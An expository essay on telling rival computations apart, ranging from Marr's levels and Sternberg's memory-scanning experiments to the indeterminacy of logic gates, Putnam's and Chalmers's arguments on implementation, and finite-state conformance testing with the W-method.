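# Telling apart the computations an AI system might be running, and what checkpoints can verify

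## Same answers, different procedures: the problem and its terms

A computation turns inputs into outputs by following a rule, and different procedures can usually carry out the same rule. One calculator might multiply 6 by 4 by adding 6 four times, while another looks up the answer in a stored table. Someone pressing the keys sees 24 either way. People who examine artificial intelligence (AI) systems are often in the same position, able to see what a system does but not how. This matters in practice because two procedures that have agreed on every case so far can give different results on the next. The two calculators would do so if someone entered a pair of numbers missing from the table.

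Two procedures are *rival computations* if each would account for all the evidence an examiner has about a system. Much of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from cognitive psychology, where researchers met the problem decades ago in studying people, whose mental procedures they could not observe directly.

### Function, algorithm and implementation

A *function* here is a pairing of inputs with outputs, such as 6 and 4 with 24. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure for getting from the inputs to the outputs. The *implementation* is the physical process, in silicon, brass or neurons, that carries out the steps. The vision scientist David Marr made a similar division famous in his 1982 book *Vision*, where he called the three levels the computational level, the level of representation and algorithm, and the implementation level. In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation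 and Brain*, Love (2015) writes that for a digital computer these correspond to the specification a program has to meet, the program, and the hardware. Love doubts that the levels can be separated so neatly in a brain.

In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) discuss Marr's own example of an adding machine. At the computational level, the machine adds, and its inputs and outputs stand for numbers. The algorithmic level includes whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. This choice affects the steps, since carrying a 1 in binary is a different operation from merging five I's into a V. Marr's three levels are ways of analysing one mechanism, unlike the levels in "neuron, brain region, brain", where each item is part of the next.

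Marr also wanted the computational level to explain *why* a system computes one function rather than another. Bechtel and Shagrir think most commentators have overlooked this. One of their examples is the neural integrator, a brainstem network that receives signals for eye velocity and sends out signals for eye position. It computes integration, the calculus operation that adds up velocity over time. The reason it integrates lies outside the network. The distance between one eye position and the next is the integral of the eye's velocity, so a network that factorised numbers instead would send the eyes to the wrong place. We can know this without knowing how the neurons carry out the integration.

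Two algorithms are *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same function. *Strong equivalence* means being the same algorithm, which also depends on what happens between input and output. Following the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, the philosopher Buller defines strong equivalence exactly in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Procedures P1 and P2 are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and their intermediate states correspond on any system able to run both. Each intermediate state S of P1 must have exactly one counterpart f(S) in P2, and whenever P1 takes the system from S1 to S2, P2 must take it from f(S1) to f(S2).

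Buller tries the definition on an example from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. An observer guesses the rule

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

and the guess holds up, with 727 for 7 and 2528 for 8. The programmer then explains that the program really ends with + (2n − n) where the observer wrote + n. (The example holds a second lesson. The product is zero for the first five inputs, so an observer who had stopped at 5 would have got the function wrong, never mind the algorithm.) Flanagan was content to let both formulas count as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are hypotheses about what goes on inside the machine, and that they are true under different conditions: one requires the machine to pass through a state in which it has doubled n, and the other does not.

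Buller seems right about this, as long as doubling n is a step the machine actually takes. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, describes psychologists' explanations as flow diagrams made of basic operations built into the information processor. What counts as a step therefore depends on which operations the processor has. Many compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, would simplify 2n − n to n before the machine ran the code. The two source texts would still differ, but the machine would go through the same intermediate states in both cases.

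### Searching a short list from memory

A person sees the digits 3, 8, 5 and 1, then a single 5, and has to say whether the 5 was on the list. Almost everyone gets this right, but introspection doesn't help much in finding out how. The task became standard in psychology after *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) used it to time the search through memory.

His subjects were undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. On each trial, a student saw between one and six different digits, one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay came a warning signal and then the test digit. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been on the list and another if it had not. The two cases came up equally often at every list length. The eight students whose data Sternberg reported pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 percent of the test trials, so he could learn almost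 nothing about their procedure from their answers and had to infer it from how long they took to respond.

Average response time rose in a nearly perfect straight line. For a list of s digits it was about

397 + 38 × s milliseconds,

and the line accounted for 99.4 percent of the variance in the averages. In a second experiment six other students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind for a whole run of trials, and the slope again came out at about 38 milliseconds per digit.

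A serial search, which compares the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, would produce such a line. If each comparison takes b milliseconds on average, and everything else (seeing the digit, moving the arm) takes a milliseconds, the total time is a + b × s. Sternberg therefore interpreted the slope, b, as the time one comparison takes. This implies 25 to 30 comparisons a second, about four times as fast as people can silently say the names of digits.

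He could also tell two serial searches apart. A search that stops at the first match makes (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the digit is on the list, or 3.5 instead of 6 for a six-digit list. Its line for "yes" answers should therefore be half as steep as its line for "no" answers. For lists of two to six digits, the measured slopes differed by 3.1 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.2, so the difference was not reliable. Sternberg concluded that the search is *exhaustive*, meaning that it runs through the whole list even after a match. He pointed out that if checking for a match were slow and interrupted the scan, one check at the end could be quicker than a check after every digit.

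A parallel search, which compares the test digit with all the remembered digits at once, was harder to exclude. Response times would stay flat if all the comparisons began and ended together, and they did not. But suppose that each comparison takes a random time, with an average of 38 milliseconds and the exponential distribution often used for waiting times, and that running several together slows none of them. The search is over when the slowest comparison is over, which takes on average

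38 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s) milliseconds.

The parallel search would take 38 milliseconds for one digit and about 93 for six, whereas the serial search would take 228 for six. In the parallel search, each further digit adds less time than the one before. Sternberg applied a general upper bound on how much a parallel process with independent comparison times could slow down as digits are added, and the measured increase exceeded it.

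*Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990), a review of the controversy, describes a gap in the exclusion. It covered parallel searches whose comparisons run at full speed however many there are, but not those with *limited capacity*, in which each comparison slows as their number grows.

A simple model shows how a parallel search can imitate a serial one. The search shares a fixed total capacity equally among the digits it has not finished. With all the capacity on one digit, comparisons finish at a rate v, where 1/v is 38 milliseconds. With k digits unfinished, each comparison proceeds at the rate v/k. The chance that one of them finishes in the next instant depends on the sum of their rates, k × v/k, which equals v. The average wait for the next finish is therefore 38 milliseconds however many digits remain, and a list of s digits takes 38 × s milliseconds on average, the same straight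 line that a serial search would produce.

When a serial search's comparison times are exponentially distributed, the parallel model's waits between finishes have the same distribution. The two models then match in the full distribution of total times, not only the average, at every list length, so more data from Sternberg's experiment would not separate them. Townsend concludes that a rising straight line primarily shows a limit on capacity, which could come from a serial process, a parallel one or a mixture. A flat line is more informative because, under certain conditions, it is strong evidence for parallel processing.

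Some psychologists preferred to keep calling the process serial because that was the simpler account. Townsend replies that simplicity is hard to measure, and that it isn't clear the serial account is simpler. When practice flattens the line, it may be simpler to suppose that a parallel search has gained capacity than that a serial search has become parallel. He also warns that people who agree to call a process "as if serial" soon call it "serial". Buller's paper is an example. He too rejects simplicity as a way of choosing between algorithms, because the brain may not be efficient, but his evidence is Sternberg's exhaustive scan, and he takes it as established that the students were scanning serially.

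Later experiments distinguished serial from parallel search better by changing what they measured. In one design, every item is a target and the experimenter varies the number of items. A serial search that stops at the first match takes the same time however many there are, while many parallel searches get faster as the number grows. By Townsend's account, the results mostly favour parallel processing. Another design slows down two comparisons, first separately and then together, and assumes that each manipulation affects only its own comparison. In a serial search the delays add up, while in an exhaustive parallel search with independent comparisons the joint delay is smaller than the sum. Such tests can separate broad classes of models, but Townsend expects the results to depend on the patterns used, with simple ones allowing parallel processing and complex ones perhaps forcing people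 to go item by item.

### Checkpoints

In all of these experiments, researchers infer the steps between input and output from the input and output themselves. A *checkpoint* allows a more direct test. It is a point between input and output where an examiner can read or change a system's state and compare the result with what a proposed algorithm implies. This is a working definition, since the word has no standard one in this sense. Machine learning already has an unrelated use of the word, for a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), kept so that engineers can go back to an earlier stage of training.

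The memory search has a natural checkpoint partway through. If someone could freeze a serial search of six digits after 100 milliseconds, some digits would be finished, at most one would be partly processed, and the rest would be untouched. In a capacity-sharing search, every unfinished digit would be partly processed. Townsend and a colleague tested for this difference by asking people for a second response to each item, hoping that partly processed items would detectably affect the second responses. Their pilot data passed the most lenient test for serial processing but had difficulty meeting the stricter ones.

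Reading a state is different from changing it. Love describes a common way of reading states in brain research, in which researchers fit a model of a mental process to people's behaviour, take a quantity from the model, and look for brain activity that rises and falls with it. In one study of how people learn to sort objects into categories, activity in the medial temporal lobes followed two such quantities, the model's recognition signal when an object appeared and the size of its correction after feedback. Love calls such a match suggestive, which is about right, because activity can follow a quantity that the brain region plays no part in computing.

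Changing the state tests whether later steps depend on it. Suppose the list is 5, 3, 8, 1, 9, 2, the test digit is 5, and a serial search goes through the list in order. Suppose also that an experimenter could replace the stored 5 with a 7 after 100 milliseconds. The serial search would almost certainly have made that comparison already, so its answer would still be "yes". In the capacity-sharing search, the comparison would probably still be in progress, and the answer could change to "no". Nobody can do this to a person, but an examiner with full access to an artificial neural network can record or overwrite any number the network computes on the way to its output.

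Even with this kind of access, researchers need a hypothesis. Love imagines a scanner that reports the state of every neuron at every moment, and doubts that the data alone would tell anyone how to teach a class or treat depression. A reading can test a proposed algorithm only if the algorithm implies what the reading should be, and if someone has specified which physical state would count as, for instance, "third digit compared". Buller goes further, arguing that no evidence, including response times, can favour one algorithm over its rivals unless each kind of state in the algorithm corresponds to a regular kind of state in the brain. He concludes that psychologists cannot study the mind's procedures separately from the brain processes that carry them out.

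### Indistinguishable relative to what?

Buller counts an observation as relevant to a choice between theories only if it gives some ground for preferring one of them to another. Probability makes the idea precise. Let A and B be two hypotheses about the computation a system is running, and let D stand for anything an examiner could observe with the access allowed. A and B are *indistinguishable relative to that evidence* if

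P(D | A) = P(D | B) for every observable D,

where P(D | A) is the probability of observing D if A is true. Bayes' theorem shows what follows:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The term in the first brackets is always 1, so no observation changes the odds between the two hypotheses. An examiner may still prefer A, but for reasons other than the data.

Whether two hypotheses can be distinguished depends on the access allowed. If an examiner sees only which lever a person pulls, all error-free searches of the list are indistinguishable. Adding response times separates the exhaustive serial search from the serial search that stops at a match, but does not separate the exhaustive search from its capacity-sharing imitator. Experiments that vary the number of targets, or slow down particular comparisons, can distinguish some of the remaining hypotheses. Anyone who claims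 that two hypotheses are indistinguishable should therefore say what the examiner could observe.

An examiner may be unable to tell two rival procedures apart for different reasons. Sometimes no fact distinguishes them. Once the compiler has reduced 2n − n to n, even a complete record of the running machine's states would not show whether it is "really" executing the longer formula. A search that switched rapidly among the digits, doing a little work on each, might raise a similar question. It would handle only one digit at any instant, but it would start new digits before finishing old ones, which the usual definition of serial processing rules out. People who knew every detail of that process could still disagree about whether to call it serial, but they would disagree only about what the word means.

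In other cases, there is a fact about which procedure is running, but the available evidence can't establish it. The serial search and its capacity-sharing imitator do different things from moment to moment, even when their total times agree. Townsend makes the same point about whole classes of models. For a given experiment, the mathematical description of the parallel class may fall entirely within that of the serial class, but a parallel machine "made out of wires, gears or neurons" need not operate as a serial one does. The examiner needs a different kind of observation, because more of the same kind won't change the odds.

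A test can also require too many trials to be practical. Suppose two models of the memory search predict average times for six-digit lists that differ by one millisecond, and a person's response times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. Reducing the standard error of the average to half a millisecond takes 40,000 trials. At Sternberg's pace of presentation, each trial lasts more than nine seconds, so the experiment would take over a hundred hours, and the subject would have to neither tire nor improve with practice. The two models are still distinguishable by the definition above, because their probabilities differ for something an examiner could observe.

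## A logic gate that computes AND or OR

A logic gate is a small circuit that combines two-valued signals into a new one. The signals are voltages, so whoever uses the gate has to decide which voltages stand for 1 and which for 0. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a two-input gate whose output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) only when both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise.

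| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high voltage stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high voltage stands for 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. The voltages are the same under both conventions, which engineers call positive and negative logic. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example around 1950.

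An examiner can know everything the gate does and still have two candidates for the function it computes, whereas in Sternberg's memory experiment the function was known and the open question was how the students computed it. Fresco and colleagues call the gate's kind of ambiguity the *indeterminacy of computation*. They start from a list of a system's physical inputs and outputs, such as the first three columns above, and label the physical quantities, always giving the same quantity the same label. If two such labellings produce functions that differ for some input, in their view the system taken by itself does not determinately compute either one. They think a system's dynamics settle its function only in special cases.

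NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is a special case. Swapping the labels turns NOT into itself, so it is called *self-dual*. There are 2^(2^n) functions from n inputs, each 0 or 1, to a single 0 or 1, and 2^(2^(n−1)) of them are self-dual. For two inputs that is 4 out of 16, and each of the four ignores one of its inputs, so every two-input gate that depends on both has a second reading. For five inputs the share is 1 in 65,536. Fresco and colleagues use this count to argue against the idea that indeterminacy affects only tiny systems. But the count gives every function equal weight, and useful functions aren't a random sample. For example, the full adder, a standard circuit for adding one column of binary digits and a carry, is self-dual in both of its outputs.

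Quantities that vary smoothly have the same problem. A slide rule adds lengths, but its scales are logarithmic, so the user reads off a product. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir) shows that if each number x in an adding device stands for 2^x, then 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 8.

### Grouping the states

If a device has only two voltage ranges, the user can only choose which one to call 1. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a device with three ranges: low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To describe this device in 0s and 1s, the user has to group the middle range with either the low or the high range.

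| Inputs, in either order | Output | If middle is 0 | If middle is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device computes AND if the middle range counts as 0, and OR if it counts as 1. High stands for 1 and low for 0 in both descriptions.

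Grouping is different from relabelling, although swapping labels also turns AND into OR. A second device of Shagrir's shows the difference. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If the middle range counts as 0, the device computes exclusive OR (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. If the middle range counts as 1, it computes ordinary OR, and no swap of labels turns XOR into OR. When both devices receive the same two inputs and the middle range counts as 0, together they add binary digits, so 1 and 1 give 10. If the middle range counts as 1, both devices are OR gates, and 1 and 1 give 11.

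Papayannopoulos and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of indeterminacy. *Functional* indeterminacy is about how to group physical states into types, and *interpretative* indeterminacy is about what those types stand for.

An *implementation map* settles both by specifying which physical states of a system count as which states of an algorithm. A checkpoint is useless without one. Suppose a proposed algorithm implies a 1 at the output of Shagrir's first device, and the voltmeter shows 5 volts, which is in the middle range. The reading fits the proposal if that range counts as 1 and contradicts it if that range counts as 0. In a neural network, the examiner reads numbers instead of voltages but needs a map for the same reason.

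You can't always infer how a device's ranges map to 0 and 1 from the function it computes. In a third device of Shagrir's, the output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. This device computes AND whether the middle range counts as 0 or as 1. But when both inputs are in the middle range, it is turning 0 and 0 into 0 if middle counts as 0, and 1 and 1 into 1 if middle counts as 1.

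### Can a rock run any program?

If examiners could use any map they liked, we would learn almost nothing about a system from the claim that it runs a certain algorithm. The philosopher John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. Searle gave no proof, but Hilary Putnam offered one for a general claim in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for what comes after each.

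Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's proof with a rock and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam argues that the rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because signals from outside keep changing it. Each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 therefore has its own set of physical states, s1 to s7. If a means "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b means "in s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the machine's A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, take eight successive states of one system and get the sequence 10101010 from one assignment of values and 11110000 from another.

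Chalmers objects that the map must hold for what the system *would* do as well as for what it did. The rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, the transition from a to b isn't reliable, because the rock might have gone from a to something else if the surroundings had been slightly different. Second, suppose the automaton's rule also leads from a state C, which this run never reached, to a state D. Some physical state would have to count as C, and the rock, if put in that state, would have to move to one that counts as D. Putnam's map gives C no physical counterpart. Chalmers concludes that Putnam has matched only a *trace*, the record of a single run.

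This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. Chalmers himself proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial is any part that stays at whatever setting it has. The clock's states are mapped to the actual run, and each further setting of the dial supplies a run that starts from a state the map has not yet covered. Automata with inputs and outputs are harder to implement, but according to Shagrir, a system that has the right inputs and outputs needs only an additional memory that records its inputs.

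Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have components, such as a Turing machine, whose state includes every symbol on its tape. Each component of the automaton's state has to correspond to a component of the physical state, and the physical system has to follow the automaton's rule for every combination of the components' values. Few objects have the internal structure to do this for a complicated automaton. Chalmers accepts that rocks still implement very simple automata, but he needs to rule out that a rock implements everything a laptop does.

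*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, aims to show only that every open system implements the trace of a program's run over a finite period. Chalmers had already granted Putnam something close to that, so he and Bishop disagree mainly about how much a trace matters. A trace is of little use to someone examining a machine, because a log of one run, however detailed, can't show what the machine would have done with a different input, which is usually what the examiner wants to know.

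Another defect of Putnam's map is that the person writing it does all the computing. They must work out the automaton's run before they can attach each step to a minute of the rock's history. Shagrir reports that the philosopher Jack Copeland rules out labels chosen after the fact in this way. That seems a sensible rule for checkpoints too, because an examiner who adjusts the map after seeing the readings can make almost any proposed algorithm fit them.

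None of these restrictions rules out either of the gate's two maps. Both maps are simple, anyone can write them down before switching the gate on, and they hold for every pair of inputs, including pairs that nobody ever applies. Shagrir therefore treats the gate separately from Putnam's and Searle's cases. He claims only that some systems implement more than one automaton at once, and he thinks this follows even from strict accounts of implementation.

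### Meaning, mechanism or an observer

Chalmers accepts that some systems perform several computations at once. Others want to know which one counts as *the* computation, and they disagree about what determines this.

Shagrir argues that a system's computation depends on what its states represent. He imagines a sensor that implements two automata, the first of which helps with a visual task. The sensor is then moved to an auditory task, where only the second is useful. Shagrir thinks we would now classify the sensor by the second automaton, although nothing inside it has changed. Something beyond its internal physics must therefore determine the computation, and he argues that this is the content of its states. If low and middle voltages both represent apples and high voltages represent oranges, low and middle voltages count as the same state. Exchanging the fruit for colours wouldn't change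 this, as long as the same voltages still shared a meaning. Shared meaning determines how to group the voltages but not which group is 1, so we still can't tell whether the two-range gate computes AND or OR unless its voltages represent numbers or truth values.

Several philosophers who see computation as a kind of mechanism try to define it without appealing to meaning. Joe Dewhurst identifies the computation with the physical mechanism, including its voltages, so the choice between AND and OR is no longer a question about computation. Fresco and colleagues point out the awkward consequence that two AND gates, one working between 0 and 10 volts and the other between 50 and 100, would not compute the same function. Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this by ignoring the specific voltages and keeping only the pattern among the three types of state. He accepts that a device with two voltage ranges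 is then never computationally equivalent to a device with three. Shagrir finds this hard to reconcile with how people classify machines. He thinks that if a factory made sensors that all did their job by computing AND, and some turned out to have a third stable voltage, nobody would stop calling them computationally equivalent.

Gualtiero Piccinini also wants to avoid appealing to meaning, but he looks at what the device's outputs do outside it. Suppose Shagrir's first device controls a mechanical arm, which moves when the output is high and stays still when it is middle or low. Low and middle have the same effect, so on this account the device computes AND. Shagrir replies that a closer look might show the arm moving a little when the output is middle. Someone would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as movement, and the problem of grouping would recur with the arm's movements.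 An engineer might instead conclude that the device has three output values, which is Coelho Mollo's description. Shagrir claims that nobody has yet shown how a wider functional account would remove the indeterminacy in every case, not that such an account is impossible.

Hemmo and Shenker generalise the regress. They hold that nothing in a computing system, even in full physical detail, makes one of its computations the real one. The environment alone can't do so either. A laptop and its surroundings interact through both electromagnetism and gravity, and each interaction can link different properties of the laptop to different properties of the surroundings. Picking one link would require a further environment, which would raise the same question.

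Hemmo and Shenker stop the regress by identifying mental states with physical states of the brain. One property of an observer's brain *is* the observer's experience, and the laptop's computation is the one linked to that property. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks of minds as computations, because it rules out the same kind of mental state occurring in physically different kinds of system. That possibility was one of the main reasons for the computational view.

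Fresco and colleagues don't regard indeterminacy as a problem to be solved. Their main example is a neuron in the locust's visual system, whose firing peaks when an approaching object reaches a certain apparent size and typically sets off the locust's escape. The neuroscientist Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues asked whether the neuron adds or multiplies two signals, which represent the object's angular size and angular velocity. Addition could not fit the firing rates they measured. They concluded that the neuron multiplies roughly as a slide rule does, by adding logarithms and then undoing the logarithm just before it fires.

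That research settled what the whole neuron does, but not what happens in the middle zone, where the signals merge. The zone sums its inputs, which are logarithms of other quantities, so it can count as adding the inputs or as multiplying those quantities. The parts before and after it use the multiplication, and other parts might one day use the addition. Fresco and colleagues suggest that in cases like this, a researcher may at most be able to establish what one part computes given what the surrounding parts compute.

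For an engineered system, an answer relative to a labelling is often good enough. "This gate computes AND if high voltage is 1" is a definite claim that we can test with a voltmeter. The philosophers disagree about whether anything makes that labelling the correct one.

### Fixed ends, free middle

The way people use a system often settles how to label its inputs and outputs. People agree on what a calculator's keys mean and how to read its display, but a wire halfway through has no agreed meaning. This leaves several kinds of freedom in choosing labels, and some matter much more than others.

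The least troublesome kind is relabelling. Suppose a circuit's output is high only when inputs a, b and c are all high, and the circuit works through an internal wire, w, that is high only when a and b are. High means 1 on the inputs and the output. If high also means 1 on w, the circuit consists of two AND gates. If high means 0 on w, the first gate computes NAND (AND followed by NOT), and the second outputs 1 only when w is 0 and c is 1. The two descriptions predict the same voltage at every point, even when an examiner forces w high or low, so no checkpoint can tell them apart. But their states and transitions match one for one, so they are strongly equivalent and give the same algorithm in two notations.

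Grouping makes a bigger difference, and here a checkpoint can help. Suppose the first three-range device sits inside a larger circuit and its output wire feeds the rest. One account has the wire carrying a AND b, with low and middle as the same state. Its rival has the wire carrying a OR b, with middle and high as the same state. If the first account is right about how the circuit uses the wire, switching the wire between low and middle never affects the final output. If the second is right, switching between middle and high never affects it. Both can hold only if the wire makes no difference at all. So whenever the output does depend on the wire, at least one of the accounts is wrong, and an examiner who can set the voltage can find out which. (Both may be wrong, since the circuit may use all three levels.)

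Shagrir considers a similar case, in which two automata have the same inputs and outputs, but one has two internal states where the other has one. He would decide between the automata by asking whether the two states differ in content. An examiner who can intervene could also swap one state for the other and see whether anything later changes.

The examiner's advantage depends on the map staying simple, with one wire for each step of the algorithm. Putnam considered what happens without that restriction, using a machine that receives the string 111111 at 12:00 and prints 11 at 12:07. If any combination of the machine's total physical states may count as an internal state, the machine can be mapped to every automaton that would have turned the first string into the second. Putnam concluded that having a certain internal organisation would then mean only behaving as if one had it. Chalmers's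 condition on components is meant to block this result by tying the parts of the algorithm to parts of the machine.

That condition is harder to apply to neural networks. A network may spread one quantity over many of its numbers and use each number for several quantities, so a map that uses one number at a time can miss an algorithm that is there. Researchers therefore allow maps that combine many numbers. But according to a recent theorem, under certain assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the maps can combine numbers freely enough.

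## A sealed machine tested only through its inputs and outputs

Suppose an examiner can only feed symbols to a machine and record what comes out, and everyone agrees on what the symbols mean, so the logic gate's ambiguity doesn't arise. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that for any machine with a finite number of states, and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. This holds even if the examiner can experiment on several identical copies of the machine.

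Any finite set of tests has a longest test, of N symbols. A second machine can match the first for N symbols and then behave differently, and it will still pass every test in the set. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives a version of this argument.

A parity counter receives 0s and 1s and, after each symbol, outputs "even" or "odd" depending on how many 1s have arrived so far. It needs only two states.

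| State | If the input is 0 | If the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even | outputs "even", stays in this state | outputs "odd", moves to the odd state |
| odd | outputs "odd", stays in this state | outputs "even", moves to the even state |

A rival machine gives the same outputs for the first 1,000 symbols and then swaps "odd" and "even". It has to track how many symbols have arrived as well as the parity. This takes 2,001 states: one at the start, two for each count from 1 to 999, and two for everything from 1,000 on. Eleven binary memory cells, which have 2,048 settings, are enough to store the state, while the ordinary counter needs one cell.

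If no test is longer than 1,000 symbols, both machines will always produce the same outputs, so no number of tests changes the odds between them. One test of 1,001 symbols separates them, but another rival inverts only after 1,001 symbols, and so on. The examiner can rule out any particular rival but never all of them.

Random testing supports a weaker claim. If a machine gives the right output on 3,000 random inputs, an examiner can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs drawn from the same distribution. Running the rival machine for longer than the tests did takes it outside that distribution, so the estimate no longer applies.

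### Limiting the number of states

The rival needs many more states than the counter, so an examiner who knows that the machine has few states can rule out the rival. In 1964 Frederick Hennie studied *checking experiments*, input sequences for which only a correct machine gives the right outputs, among machines with a limited number of states. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently found a general way to construct such tests, the W-method. It starts from a *specification*, a description of the machine that should be in the box. In the simplest case, a machine that passes the tests and has no more states than the specification must give the right output for every possible input. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) points out that this guarantee is strong because a finite set of tests covers infinitely many inputs.

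Each test joins three strings, and Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write the whole set as

P · I^(≤ k+1) · W.

P is a *state cover*, a set of strings that includes one leading from the start to each state of the specification. For the parity counter, the empty string leads to the even state and 1 leads to the odd state. The middle part contains every string of input symbols up to length k + 1, where k is the number of *surplus* states the real machine might have beyond those in the specification. W is a *characterisation set*, whose strings produce different outputs from different states. The string 0 is enough here because it produces "even" from one state and "odd" from the other.

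With no surplus states, the possible middles are the empty string, 0 and 1. Joining the parts gives 0, 00, 10, 100 and 110. The examiner can drop 0 and 10 because longer tests begin with them, which leaves 00, 100 and 110.

| Test | Right outputs |
|---|---|
| 00 | even, even |
| 100 | odd, odd, odd |
| 110 | odd, even, even |

Suppose a sealed machine with at most two states passes all three tests. It outputs "even" for a 0 at the start and "odd" for a 0 that follows a 1, so the 1 must have moved it from its start state to a second state, and it has no others. After an initial 0, another 0 produces "even", so the machine is back in its start state. After 10, another 0 produces "odd", so it is still in the second state. After 11, a 0 produces "even", so it has returned to the start state. The examiner now knows the output and next state for both symbols in both states, and they match those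 of the parity counter.

The argument depends at every step on the limit on the number of states. If the machine could have a third state, a 0 might produce "even" from a state the examiner had never encountered, and the next symbol could produce any output. The machine must also be deterministic, accept every symbol in every state, and not change between tests. The examiner must be able to reset it before each test, and the specification must not contain two states that behave alike.

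Passing the tests establishes the machine's function, but not necessarily its algorithm. For example, a machine that counts 1s modulo 4 (it goes through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0) and outputs whether the count is even has four states, but it gives the same output as the two-state counter on every input. If the examiner knows that the machine has only two states, passing also establishes how it moves between them. Its states then match the specification's one for one, as strong equivalence requires, at least for the states between symbols. The tests still don't show what happens inside the machine while it handles a single symbol.

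Engineers also use these tests when they have no specification. In *active automata learning*, a program builds a hypothetical machine from the responses it has collected, tests the real machine against this hypothesis, and revises the hypothesis when a test fails. The final hypothesis is only as reliable as the assumed limit on how many more states the real machine has than the hypothesis.

### The cost of surplus states

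For the parity counter, the W-method produces 3 × 2^k tests, where k is the number of surplus states, after the examiner removes any that are prefixes of longer tests. Because there are two input symbols, each surplus state doubles the number of tests. Ten surplus states multiply it by 1,024, and thirty multiply it by about a billion.

| Surplus states | Tests | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
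| 0 | 3 | almost none |
| 10 | 3,072 | 3 seconds |
| 30 | 3.2 thousand million | 37 days |
| 50 | 3.4 million thousand million | about 107,000 years |

More generally, for a specification with n states and s input symbols, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives an upper bound on the number of tests that grows as n² × s^(k+1), up to a constant factor. Testing a larger specification is feasible because the bound grows only with the square of n, but it grows exponentially with k, the number of surplus states.

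A cleverer method can't avoid this growth. Moore used combination locks as an example, and the parity counter can be turned into one. The modified counter works normally unless its first 30 input symbols match a secret string, in which case it inverts its outputs from then on. It needs only 30 surplus states, one for each stage of progress through the string. Inverting the outputs takes no more states, because after a match the machine can switch to the ordinary counter's state for the opposite parity. There are 2^30 possible secret strings, and each test can begin with only one of them, so any set of tests that catches every such machine contains at least 2^30 tests.

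The rival that waits for 1,000 symbols passes every test run by an examiner who allows for ten surplus states, because none of those tests is longer than 13 symbols. The guarantee is still correct, because it applies only to machines with at most 12 states and the rival has 2,001. Only the assumed limit on states rules out the rival. To cover the rival by this method, the examiner would have to allow for 1,999 surplus states, and the number of tests would have more than 600 digits.

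Vaandrager and Melse doubt that testers of a sealed machine can usually justify a small limit, because each extra yes-or-no variable in an implementation can double its number of states. Ten extra memory cells turned the parity counter into its rival, and a tester could easily overlook ten cells in a real device.

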